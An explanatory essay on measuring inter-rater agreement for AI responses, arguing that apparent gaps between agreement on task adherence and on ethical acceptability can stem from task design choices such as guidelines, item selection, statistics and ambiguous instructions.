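# Comparing rater agreement on task adherence and on ethics: how task design can create or hide a gap

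## The comparison and the inference drawn from it

Inter-rater agreement is the degree to which people who judge the same things separately reach the same verdicts. Doctors measure it to find out how far they can rely on a diagnostic reading, and AI researchers do the same for human labels. Much of what developers know about a chatbot comes from such labels, which record raters' judgments of its responses to requests. Developers use them to train or test the system.

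When raters judge task adherence, they decide whether a response did what the instruction asked. When they judge ethical acceptability, they decide whether the response, or complying with the request at all, is morally acceptable. Raters often seem to agree more about adherence than about acceptability, and some people take that gap as evidence that human intentions are easier to specify and check than human values. But the size of the gap, and even its direction, can depend on how researchers set up the two rating tasks.

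OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a commentary on the company's public description of how its models should behave, contains an example that can be used as an item. An item is what raters judge, usually one request with one response. In this one, a user wants help writing a business plan to start a tobacco company, and the response notes that the industry is competitive and heavily regulated, then sets out a structured plan. Almost any rater would agree that the response did what the user asked, but raters could easily disagree about whether it is acceptable. One might think that the trade is legal and that adults may choose to smoke, while another might think that nobody should help to sell a product that kills its customers.

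OpenAI treats this response as correct and treats as a violation an alternative that opens with ethical questions for the user to settle before any business model. The company reasons that training a model to obey only the instructions OpenAI thought good for society would require OpenAI to judge morality very broadly, in areas where people do not all accept one correct answer. The alternative also shows that task adherence is not always easy to judge. A rater who wanted a plan straight away would mark it as failing the task, while a more patient rater might accept the questions as a first step.

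### From agreement to tractability

The inference under test has three steps:

1. Raters agree more about whether a response did what the instruction asked than about whether it was ethically acceptable.
2. So what someone asked for is easier to specify and to check than what is right.
3. So aiming an AI system at its operator's intentions is more tractable than aiming it at human values.

Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) come close to inferring checkability from agreement in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. To test how well language models can grade other language models, they built a set of 419 pairs of responses. In each pair, one response follows the instruction and the other strays from it. They call instruction following an "objective" criterion and report that their expert annotators agreed 94% of the time. Agreement was 66% and 63% in two earlier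 collections, where people had only said which response they preferred.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave the older distinction between intentions and values an influential form in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018). Under Christiano's definition, an AI is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants, and working out which thing is right is a separate problem. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano used the narrower name "intent alignment". The definition concerns motive, so an assistant who buys apples in the mistaken belief that the operator likes them still counts as aligned, even if the operator prefers oranges. A rater who saw only the shopping might well record a failure, so task adherence is at best an indirect sign of intent alignment. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, Herd (2024) made the tractability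 claim explicitly, arguing that following instructions avoids "the hard problem of specifying human values" and that the operator can check the system's understanding by asking how it would interpret a command. Herd does not base this claim on rater agreement. In a follow-up, *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), Herd is less confident that the approach is easy but still considers it probably easier than full value alignment.

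In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished six things an AI system could align with: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. Values here mean what the system morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. Gabriel does not think the list divides neatly into easy and hard. A system may need a grasp of values just to understand an intention, most plainly when the instruction is to "do what is best for everyone". Because moral beliefs vary widely, Gabriel concludes that theorists should look for fair principles that people with different beliefs could endorse. Other writers group intentions and values together. LaCroix (2026) observes in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that alignment is usually described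 as acting in accordance with human "intentions or values". *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) calls both phrases extremely broad and underspecified. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), OpenAI says it wants models to understand both intentions and values while remaining faithful to human intent.

### Measuring agreement

The first step of the inference is an empirical claim, and testing it requires measuring agreement on each kind of judgment. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of rater pairs that give the same label to the same item. With two raters, this is the share of items on which their labels match. Suppose raters A and B each read the same 100 responses and mark yes or no for whether each response did what the user asked.

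| | B says yes | B says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says yes | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| A says no | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The two raters both say yes to 45 of the 100 responses and both say no to another 45, so their raw agreement is 90%. Each rater says yes half of the time. If they labeled responses at random at that rate, they would both say yes to 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of them and both say no to another 25%, so they would agree 50% of the time by chance.

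Kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement that raters reach beyond what their label frequencies would produce by chance, divided by the most that they could have reached beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For the table, kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, suggest that people often find kappa easier to understand in terms of disagreement. Raters A and B disagreed on 10% of the items, which is a fifth of the 50% expected by chance, so kappa is 1 − 1/5 = 0.80.

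*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, reports figures like these. People judged whether model responses committed specific violations from a rubric (a written list of criteria). Across 90 comparisons between pairs of human raters, raw agreement was 88.9% and kappa was 0.76.

The agreement expected by chance can differ from 50%. Vanbelle and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which two obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate. One calls 6 of them abnormal, the other calls 9 abnormal, and their labels match on 17, so raw agreement is 85%. Expected agreement is the chance that both say abnormal (0.30 × 0.45) plus the chance that both say normal (0.70 × 0.55), which comes to 0.52. Kappa is then 0.33 / 0.48, or about 0.69. Because expected agreement is calculated from the labels, kappa depends on the mix of items as well as on the raters, and it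 can fall a long way when nearly every item gets the same label. This is Cohen's kappa, which is for two raters. Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to more raters by averaging observed agreement over all pairs.

### Confounds

A large apparent gap is easy to find. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how language models refuse requests, had two annotators sort 100 responses into full compliance, partial compliance and non-compliance. They agreed on every response, for a kappa of 1.00. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test for harms to disabled people, raters labelled model responses harmful or safe, and their kappa averaged 0.31, ranging from 0.10 to 0.72. Compliance is close to task adherence and harm is close to ethical acceptability, so a reader could take the difference between 1.00 and 0.31 as strong support for the first step.

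The studies also differ in other ways, however. Both annotators marked 77 of the 100 responses in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* as non-compliant, and a refusal is usually easy to recognise. The *DisaBench* raters judged responses about disability, and their own experiences of disability differed. When they rated the prompts, each gave the highest harm ratings to categories close to their own experience. Any of these differences could produce a gap between the two kappas, even if ethics is no harder to agree on.

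A difference of this sort is a confound, which here means anything other than subject that differs between two rating tasks and could explain the gap in agreement. The term comes from research on causes, and *A critical appraisal of epidemiological studies comes from basic knowledge* gives a medical example. A large study of intrauterine devices found more salpingitis, an infection of the fallopian tubes, soon after insertion. But the increase was not significant among married or cohabiting women who reported a single recent partner. Exposure to sexually transmitted disease apparently caused much of the increase that had seemed to come from the device. One remedy is to study only women with similar exposure, which epidemiologists call restriction. Another is matching, where researchers make the compared groups alike on the suspect variable.

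The figures from Zeng and colleagues suggest how much a confound could affect agreement. Against the 50% chance baseline they use, their 94% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.88, while the 66% and 63% from the earlier collections correspond to 0.32 and 0.26. This gap is nearly as wide as the one between *You Shouldn't Have Asked* and *DisaBench*, even though nobody had asked the raters an ethical question.

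The difference between a confounder and a mediator, which *Common mistakes in biostatistics* (2024) describes for medicine, complicates the comparison. A confounder lies outside the causal path under study, while a mediator is part of how the cause brings about the outcome. Suppose that raters disagree about ethics because the researchers gave them no criteria. If the researchers could have written some, the omission is a confounder. If nobody could write criteria that captured what the question was about, the lack of criteria is part of what makes ethics hard, and a study that equalises criteria across the two tasks removes some of what it was meant to measure. A researcher cannot tell which of these is true from agreement figures alone.

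Five choices in the design of a rating study can act as confounds:

- The standard that raters apply. They may have a supplied standard, written criteria that they must follow whatever they themselves think, or they may give their own judgment. Adherence raters always have at least the instruction in front of them. OpenAI reports that its own staff often reach real consensus about model behaviour once they write the tradeoffs down precisely, so a lack of written criteria may explain some of the disagreement about values.
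- The items. A set of clear instructions and obvious successes will produce high agreement, and so will a set of flagrant harms. Zeng and colleagues examined every pair in their set, and changed or discarded those where neither response was objectively better.
- The form of the judgment, which can be a single overall verdict or a separate verdict on each of several criteria, and can use a yes or no, a scale, or a choice between two responses.
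- The raters themselves: how many there are, what they know, how alike they are, and whether they helped to write the scheme they apply.
- The statistic. The table above yields both 90% and 0.80. An author who quotes raw agreement for adherence and kappa for ethics has created a gap by arithmetic.

### What would count as a deep difference

The subject itself becomes a serious explanation only for a gap that survives when researchers have matched all five. The same people would judge the same items in the same form, with equally explicit standards for both questions, and the researchers would compute the same statistic for each. (Whether even that gap would show that intentions are the more tractable target is a further question, since raters judge finished responses while developers have to specify goals in advance.)

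Some existing comparisons match part of the task design across the two judgments, and their results differ. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, had three annotators label 100 everyday moral dilemmas, each with two possible actions. Fleiss's kappa was 0.92 on which action would be better for the person described, and 0.71 on whether that person played a good, bad or neutral role. The raters, dilemmas and statistic were the same for both questions, so they cannot explain the difference. The form of the judgment might explain it, since the role question had three possible answers and the benefit question only two. The standard might also explain it, since annotators had to judge the benefit question only by that person's interest and set overall moral quality aside. The benefit question is also not a task adherence judgment, so the result shows that a gap in agreement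 can remain after some matching, but not that the gap between task adherence and ethics does.

*ABHBench* (2026), a test built on dilemmas between humans and androids, shows no such gap. Three of its authors rated 63 possible actions on three dimensions, including obedience, using the same three-point scale for each, and Fleiss's kappa exceeded 0.80 on all three. The raters were colleagues scoring their own benchmark, which probably raised their agreement. They disagreed about obedience mainly in cases where nobody had given an explicit command. One author scored an android's escape through a window as defiance of her owner, and another pointed out that the owner was attacking her at the time and had not ordered her to do anything. They resolved this by limiting obedience ratings to explicit commands and clear legal norms.

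## Whether raters apply a written standard or their own judgment

Adherence raters can usually check a response against the instruction, but ethics raters often have no written standard and must use their own judgment. Two ethics raters assessing the tobacco business plan, for example, may choose different moral standards. The lack of a shared standard could by itself make ethics raters disagree more than adherence raters.

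Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call labelling by a supplied standard "prescriptive" and labelling by own judgment "descriptive". A descriptive study works like an opinion survey, so disagreement may simply reflect different beliefs. In a prescriptive study, disagreement means that some raters misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate, so a low kappa could indicate a fault to repair. Many datasets fall between the two. In one that Röttger and colleagues reviewed, the researchers gave raters 11 detailed criteria for hate speech, but one criterion was whether a tweet used a "problematic" hashtag, which each rater had to decide alone.

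### An experiment on guidance

Röttger and colleagues also measured how much the choice of mode matters. They recruited 60 crowd workers in the UK and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. Every worker labelled the same 200 Twitter posts, in the same order, as hateful or not. The posts came from an older collection, where three annotators had labelled each one. The researchers chose only posts on which those annotators had split two to one, half with a majority for "hateful" and half with a majority against.

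The groups differed in what they read before labelling:

- The own-judgment group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The researchers asked for each worker's own opinion and told them to disregard what other people might think.
- The guideline group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" The researchers asked for objective judgments, told workers to disregard their personal feelings, and linked to detailed guidelines.
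- The short-definition group answered the same question about criteria, but had only a brief definition. It counted a post as hate speech if it was abusive and aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one.

| Group | Raw agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Rater pairs disagreed on a post about 6% of the time with detailed guidelines and 26% of the time when using their own judgment. The difference in agreement was statistically significant. The chance correction does not explain it, because the correction was similar for both groups. The published figures imply that the agreement expected by chance was about 67% in the own-judgment group and just over 71% in the guideline group.

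The short-definition group was included because the guideline group both answered a different question and had more to read than the own-judgment group. The short-definition group's kappa was 0.15, so asking about "criteria" and adding a brief definition was not enough to produce agreement. The posts its members disagreed about did not differ systematically from those the own-judgment group disagreed about, which suggests that they fell back on their personal views.

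However, the design does not fully isolate the effect of the guidelines. According to the printed prompts, only the guideline group read the sentence about disregarding personal feelings. That sentence may have caused some of the rise from 0.15 to 0.78, and a fourth group given the sentence without the guidelines would have shown how much. It seems unlikely to account for most of the rise, since workers who set their feelings aside would still have needed another basis for their ratings.

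An earlier randomised test had the same result for short definitions. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017), Ross, Rist and colleagues had 56 people judge 20 German tweets about refugees. Twenty-five of them saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet, and the other 31 saw no definition. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure based on disagreement that allows any number of raters. Alpha was between 0.18 and 0.29 for both groups on all three questions, and the definition did not consistently raise it. But the definition did change people's answers, since those who saw it wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% for those who did not.

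Both experiments concern hate speech in tweets, and neither includes AI responses. Röttger and colleagues tested one set of guidelines on posts they had chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them, so there was more disagreement to remove than in an ordinary sample. Neither experiment also asked its raters about task adherence, so the results do not measure the gap between adherence and ethics. But they do show that guidance can change kappa by 0.58 on a morally loaded question, almost three times the difference that Shafiei and colleagues found between their questions about benefit and moral role.

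### How much a written standard has to settle

Most newer studies of AI safety labels have no comparison group without guidance, but they show how much agreement varies among raters who all have a written standard. In *CourtGuard* (2026), three people judged the safety of AI responses under a policy from MLCommons, an industry consortium. Fleiss's kappa averaged 0.786 over nine sets of items, very close to the figure for the guideline group in the hate speech experiment. It ranged from 0.475 on one set to 1.00 on two others, even though the policy was the same.

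Raters can disagree about what a written standard requires, even when it is long and detailed. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave three language models the whole of OpenAI's Model Spec and had them judge whether responses complied with it. Each pair of models agreed about 70% of the time, and Fleiss's kappa was 0.42. The requests were deliberately hard, each setting two legitimate values against each other, but Zhang and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to different readings of the document's principles. A rater who must weigh two broad principles against each other still has to use their own judgment, even when the standard has hundreds of paragraphs.

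The wording of a single rule can also affect agreement, at least among models. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. Five other models judged whether real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. The researchers then had a model reword five ambiguous rules. To test the new versions, they had one model judge 5,000 new conversations in the role of twelve interpreters, each using a strategy from legal practice, such as reading a rule narrowly or broadly. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all the interpreters agree and 1 when they split evenly. For a rule about minimising long-term risks to humanity, rewording cut average entropy from 0.337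 to 0.016.

Of the newer studies, this one comes closest to an experiment on guidance for ethics labels, but one model playing twelve roles is a weak substitute for twelve people. The rewording may also have made some questions easier by changing their meaning. One original rule required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, while the revision required only that it not promote or condone them. A response about pasta doesn't address any of these practices, so interpreters could disagree about whether it satisfies the original rule, but it plainly satisfies the revision. Most of the seven people who compared the chosen revisions with the originals saw no substantial change in meaning, but He and colleagues caution that consistent judgments don't necessarily match what the rule's writer intended.

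Better wording may remove a disagreement or only hide it, depending on where the disagreement came from. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of disagreement in safety labelling. Raters may misunderstand the task, for instance by judging the user's request instead of the response. The policy may be ambiguous, as when it bans "offensive language" but leaves open whether a lesson may quote it. Or raters may hold different values.

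Oesterling and colleagues add that ambiguity and value difference are often hard to separate, because whoever clarifies an ambiguous policy usually has to make a moral choice. If researchers write a rule that educational quotation is acceptable, kappa will probably rise, but only because raters who still object to it have stopped recording their objection. Some would say that this turns ethics into rule-following, which is much like what adherence raters already do when they check responses against an instruction that someone else wrote.

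### When helpfulness raters disagree

Giving raters the instruction does not guarantee agreement either. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of about 21,000 rated responses that Nvidia built with some 1,000 annotators in the United States. Annotators scored each response from 0 to 4 on several attributes. The top score for helpfulness was for a response "completely aligned with the spirit of what the prompt was asking for", so the attribute is close to task adherence. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which penalises a disagreement between 0 and 4 much more than one between 0 and 1.

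In the initial collection, weighted kappa for helpfulness was only 0.465, even though the annotators had both the instruction and written guidelines. It later reached 0.706 and finally 0.791. It would be easy to read these figures as the effect of better and better guidance, but only the first rise involved any clarification, and that came mixed with other changes:

| Stage | Weighted kappa for helpfulness | What the team did |
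|---|---|---|
| Initial collection | 0.465 | Used the original guidelines |
| After improvements | 0.706 | Clarified edge cases; kept the three ratings that agreed most out of up to five; removed annotators who often disagreed with others or whom the vendor did not trust; reviewed annotations |
| Post-processing | 0.791 | Discarded about 10% of samples, those with a spread of more than 2 points in helpfulness |

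The clarifications filled real gaps. One explained how to score helpfulness when the user's instructions were unclear, and another explained whether to consider earlier turns of the conversation when rating coherence. But keeping only the three closest of five ratings and removing annotators who often dissent both raise agreement, whatever the guidelines contain. Wang and colleagues do not report the effect of the clarifications alone, so readers can't tell how much of the rise from 0.465 to 0.706 came from them.

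The rise from 0.706 to 0.791 involved no new guidance. Excluding responses can raise agreement without any rater changing a label. For example, raters A and B disagreed on 10 of their 100 responses. If a researcher threw out five of those ten, raw agreement would rise from 90% to about 95% and kappa from 0.80 to about 0.89. Over the whole project, Nvidia and its vendor excluded about half of the annotations. This is reasonable for a team that wants clean training data, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the differences may reflect genuine subjectivity. But it makes 0.791 a poor comparison for the kappa of an ethics study that kept every label. The 0.465 would be fairer, and it is lower than many kappas for safety and harm.

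Raters of responses can also judge by their own preference alone, as in the two earlier collections that Zeng and colleagues used for comparison. Agreement was about 65% in those collections and 93.7% for hate speech rated under detailed guidelines, so comparing these figures would show higher agreement on ethics.

### A severity rubric for clinical notes

Judging how much something matters is closer to judging ethics than judging whether a response contains a business plan is. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can spot errors in the notes of medical consultations. They wanted to grade possible errors as critical, supporting or peripheral, according to how much each would matter to the patient or the next clinician.

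The researchers first had two models grade 171 possible errors without a rubric. The models agreed on 66% of them, but kappa was only 0.177. Much of the disagreement was in one direction. Of 52 errors that one model graded as supporting, the other graded 37 as critical. The models apparently had different thresholds for calling an error critical. The researchers then wrote a rubric with definitions, examples and a fixed order of tests. The grader first asks whether a competent clinician would plausibly act differently if the error were left uncorrected, and chooses the lower grade when unsure between two. With this rubric, two models graded 683 possible errors and reached a kappa of 0.662.

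The models and the items also changed between those two figures. The models that worked without the rubric were successive generations of one family, while those that worked with it came from different families. In the original test, the two models had also graded items that matched in meaning but came from separately written lists. When Fox and colleagues kept that harder design and added the rubric, kappa was between 0.50 and 0.56. The rise from 0.177 to that range is a better estimate of the rubric's effect, and it is still large.

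All of these graders were models, and people might respond to a rubric differently. The evidence from clinicians is encouraging but small. An independent clinician who graded blind with the rubric gave the same grade as the models' panel on 9 of 12 findings and was one grade away on the other three. The study had no comparison group of clinicians without the rubric. As with the Twitter definition, the written standard also changed the verdicts. One model family graded 64% of 472 items as critical with the rubric, up from 51% without it.

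### Whether raters use the standard

Raters who are given written guidelines may not apply them. In *Let Guidelines Guide You*, Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) had two annotators label news sentences as subjective or objective under 12 written guidelines. The annotators reported that they relied increasingly on their own criteria and consulted the text mainly for hard sentences. They may still have been following guidelines they had absorbed, but the researchers could not tell from their labels. Two other annotators had to name the guideline that applied to each sentence, and the researchers derived the label from that. This pair's alpha on the resulting labels was 0.46 for one batch of 100 sentences and 0.58 for another. Their alpha on the choice of guideline was only 0.29 and 0.39, so they often reached the same label for different reasons. Naming guidelines took about 150 minutes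 a batch instead of 60. With only four annotators, the study is best taken as a warning, but having raters name the guideline they apply is a useful check.

The question raters are asked about a guideline can also affect their answers. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, in *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), invented simple rules for office clothing, school meals, pets in apartment buildings and online comments. Some participants reported whether an item had each of three prohibited features, without seeing the rule. Others saw the rule and judged whether the item broke it. Participants found fewer violations when they judged this directly, although the two procedures should logically give the same result. The difference was between 15 and 20 percentage points for meals and pets. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their verdict might harm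 someone.

The wording of the questions could easily bias a comparison of adherence and ethics. Raters answering "Does the response contain a financial plan?" report whether a feature is present, while raters answering "Does the response violate the safety policy?" give a verdict against someone or something. Even if a researcher supplied a standard for both questions, raters could still be more lenient on one. Balagopalan and colleagues measured verdicts, not kappa, but the share of items that raters call violations affects kappa by changing the agreement expected by chance.

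### Putting both questions in the same mode

A researcher who wants to compare adherence with ethics can write both questions in the same mode. Better still, the researcher can run both modes for both questions, which takes four groups of raters. The hate speech prompts adapt easily:

| | Own judgment | Supplied standard |
|---|---|---|
| Task adherence | Do you personally feel that this response did what the user asked? | Does this response meet the attached criteria for doing what the user asked? |
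| Ethical acceptability | Do you personally feel that this response is morally acceptable? | Does this response meet the attached criteria for moral acceptability? |

In a hypothetical example, raters using their own judgment reach a kappa of 0.45 on adherence and 0.20 on ethics, a gap of 0.25. With a written standard, they reach 0.80 and 0.75, a gap of 0.05. A researcher who ran only the usual versions, adherence with a standard and ethics without one, would report a gap of 0.60.

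If there is money for only two groups, the claim being tested should determine whether raters apply a written standard or their own judgment. The claim that intentions are easier to specify and check than values is about written specifications, so the versions that supply a standard test it more directly. The own-judgment versions show how much people's views differ before anyone writes a specification, which gives some indication of how contentious writing one would be.

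Several precautions keep the comparison fair:

- Assign raters to a mode at random and keep them in it. Someone who has just studied a guideline will probably carry it over into a question about personal opinion. In the test by Ross and colleagues, people who saw Twitter's definition almost always gave the same answer on whether a tweet was hate speech and whether Twitter should ban it.
- Give the two standards similar depth. The instruction alone is a thin standard for adherence, and a one-line definition is a thin one for ethics. For the tobacco plan, the adherence criteria might cover whether a response may ask questions before it gives any plan, and the ethics criteria might cover help with a trade that is legal but harmful.
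- Revise both standards the same number of times, on practice items that do not appear in the final test.
- Give both supplied-standard groups the same sentence about setting personal feelings aside, and ask both for the same kind of answer, either the presence of features or a verdict.
- Have raters name the criterion behind their answer on a sample of items, to find out whether they are using the text.
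- Calculate agreement before discarding any ratings, raters or items. If cleaning is necessary, apply the same rule to both questions and report both figures.

The published record should include the mode, the exact prompt, the full guidelines, the number of revisions and the share of labels discarded at each stage. A reader who finds only "annotators followed our guidelines" in a paper cannot tell whether the raters had a paragraph or a manual. In the hate speech experiment, kappa was 0.15 with a paragraph and 0.78 with a manual.

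## Ambiguous and underspecified instructions

Raters judge task adherence against the instruction. An underspecified instruction has two or more reasonable readings, so raters may choose different ones and give opposite verdicts on the same response, even though they share the same values and each judges correctly by their own reading.

Suppose a user pastes in a twelve-page report and writes "summarise this for my boss, keep it short". The response is a one-page summary with a paragraph on each main finding. One rater takes "short" to mean two or three sentences that a manager could read at a glance, and marks the response as a failure. Another takes it to mean short compared with the report, and marks the response as a success. They agree about what the response contains, and neither has made a mistake. If a researcher asked them whether the response was morally acceptable, both would say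 yes.

This item therefore lowers agreement on adherence without affecting agreement on ethics. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on why annotators disagree, makes the general point that a text can be ambiguous for one rating question but not for another. With enough items like this one, raters could agree more about ethics than about adherence.

An unclear instruction causes disagreement only when the response satisfies one reading and not the other. Both raters would pass a three-sentence summary that covered the main findings, and both would fail a ten-page one.

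A small share of such items can have a large effect. Suppose that 20% of the items in an adherence study are like the one-page summary, and that raters are equally likely to choose either reading. Two raters will then agree on half of these items. If they agree on 95% of the rest, their overall agreement is

0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.10 + 0.76 = 0.86

The unclear items lower raw agreement from 95% to 86%. If chance agreement is 50%, kappa falls from 0.90 to 0.72. The unclear items are a fifth of the total but produce about 70% of the disagreements, and a researcher who looked only at the overall figure would not know this.

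### How common unclear instructions are

The answer depends heavily on what counts as unclear. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) sampled 3,580 queries from five datasets used to test language models. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort the queries into types that could overlap.

| Type of query | Example | Share of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | What is a transformer? | 1.9% |
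| Incomplete | What is the best team in the league? | 18.3% |
| Subjective | Who is the greatest philosopher from the 20th century? | 18.7% |
| Open-ended | Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs? | 76.2% |
| Closed-ended | What is the capital of France? | 27.5% |

Open-ended queries are by far the most common, but they need not cause problems for adherence raters, who can accept many different summaries of mRNA research as doing what the user asked. Ambiguous and incomplete queries are more like the request about the boss, and together make up at most about 20% of the sample. The share is much higher under a looser test, in which three language models all classified 1,881 of the queries, just over half, as needing more context.

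### Why people prefer different responses

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, investigated why people disagree about AI responses, using individual ratings from two datasets:

- MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of responses. Four annotators compared each pair and said which response they preferred, and whether they preferred it slightly or significantly. They could also call a tie.
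- The HelpSteer2 data contain about 12,000 pairs, including the high-disagreement samples that Nvidia had discarded. Three to five annotators gave each response its own score from 1 to 5 for overall helpfulness. The researchers treated a difference of 1 between two scores as a slight preference and a difference of 2 or more as a significant one.

They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, but excluded pairs where every annotator called a tie or had only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Under a stricter definition, which required each response to have at least one annotator who significantly preferred it, the shares of diverging pairs were 11% for MultiPref and 15% for HelpSteer2. Which dataset has more divergence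 therefore depends on the definition.

The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of them then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to test whether they could apply the list consistently. Because a pair can have several causes, they measured their agreement in two ways. Kappa, which counted only identical sets of causes as a match, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, with partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. The frequencies below are rough, because even the people who wrote the list agreed only moderately about why the annotators disagreed.

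| Cause of divergence | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Style: length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style: format | 20% | 32% |
| Style: aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style: complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals: safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals: limits of the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals: one response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals: both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
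| Errors | 14% | 24% |

One of the underspecified prompts was "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is database software). One response introduced itself as a server and described its strengths. The other displayed a command prompt. Both are reasonable ways to pretend to be a server, so raters who read the instruction differently could disagree about which response had done the task.

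If these samples are representative, underspecification contributed to disagreement on about 8% of all MultiPref pairs and 5% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. The share of underspecified instructions is probably higher, because both responses to an unclear instruction can be based on the same reading, in which case the ambiguity doesn't cause disagreement.

The 39% and 24% are rates of disagreement about which response annotators preferred or how helpful each one was, not about task adherence. Two people can agree that both responses did what the user asked but still prefer different ones. This often happens with length and detail, the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. A rater who likes brief answers has no reason to fail a long one on adherence if the user said nothing about length. But if the user wrote "keep it short", raters with different tastes in length could also disagree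 about adherence.

Some of the disagreement may also be ethical. In MultiPref, safety refusals were a cause in 16% of diverging pairs. When one prompt asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one response offered some and the other said that physical discipline was not acceptable. A preference for either response could reflect a moral view as well as a view of what the user wanted. A researcher who used overall preference to measure adherence would therefore include some ethical judgment on both sides of the comparison.

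As with the opening questions in the tobacco example, raters may disagree about whether a response that asks for clarification has done the task. Zhang and colleagues tested how a language model scored responses to underspecified prompts. On average, it gave 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several readings and 6.94 to those that asked the user to clarify. Human raters might score them differently.

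### Agreement on different kinds of task

Agreement also varies with the kind of instruction. For *HREF*, a test of instruction following, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected human judgments on 438 instructions in 11 categories. For each instruction, they compared responses from four models with a response from one fixed model, which gave 1,752 pairs. Four annotators judged each pair, choosing the better response or a tie. The researchers measured how often each annotator's choice matched the most common choice of the other three, then averaged the four results.

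| Category | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Open question answering | 59.5% |
| Brainstorming | 62.6% |
| Synthesis of several documents | 62.8% |
| Summarisation | 63.4% |
| Generation | 66.3% |
| Classification | 69.8% |
| Rewriting | 69.9% |
| Fact checking | 71.0% |
| Closed question answering | 71.9% |
| Extraction | 73.8% |
| Reasoning over numerical data | 74.3% |
| All categories | 67.0% |

Choosing responses at random would have matched the annotators 48.2% of the time. The researchers attribute the low agreement to responses that differ in several ways at once, such as content, detail and tone, which people weigh differently. Agreement was higher where annotators could easily verify the answer. It was also fairly high for rewriting tasks, and the researchers note that many of these ask for a specific tone or format, which a rater can check.

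These judgments are also preferences, since the guidelines told annotators to consider whether a response was helpful, natural and accurate, and which one they personally preferred, as well as whether it precisely followed the instruction. Annotators could also disagree when the instruction was clear, if the two responses were similar in quality. So the figures show that agreement can vary by 15 percentage points within what researchers call instruction following, but not how much underspecification matters.

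In a drug-discovery study, experts rated scope adherence directly and agreed on it less than on any other dimension. Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026), in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, had five researchers in AI for chemistry rate 30 outputs from ChatInvent, an AI assistant that the drug company AstraZeneca uses. The experts rated each output on four dimensions, using the same written descriptions. Fleiss's kappa was 0.63 for completeness, or how much of the required information the output contains, and between 0.12 and 0.27 for relevance, structural clarity and scope adherence. All three of the lower values are below the average of 0.31 for harm in *DisaBench*.

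Experts used the scope adherence rubric to judge whether the assistant operated within its intended scope and used its capabilities appropriately. They rated each output "below target", "on target" or "above target". Of the 30 outputs, one expert rated one below target, while another rated 13 below target. Granqvist and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to different readings of the rubric. The experts agreed much more about completeness, perhaps because they could see notes on what each answer should include.

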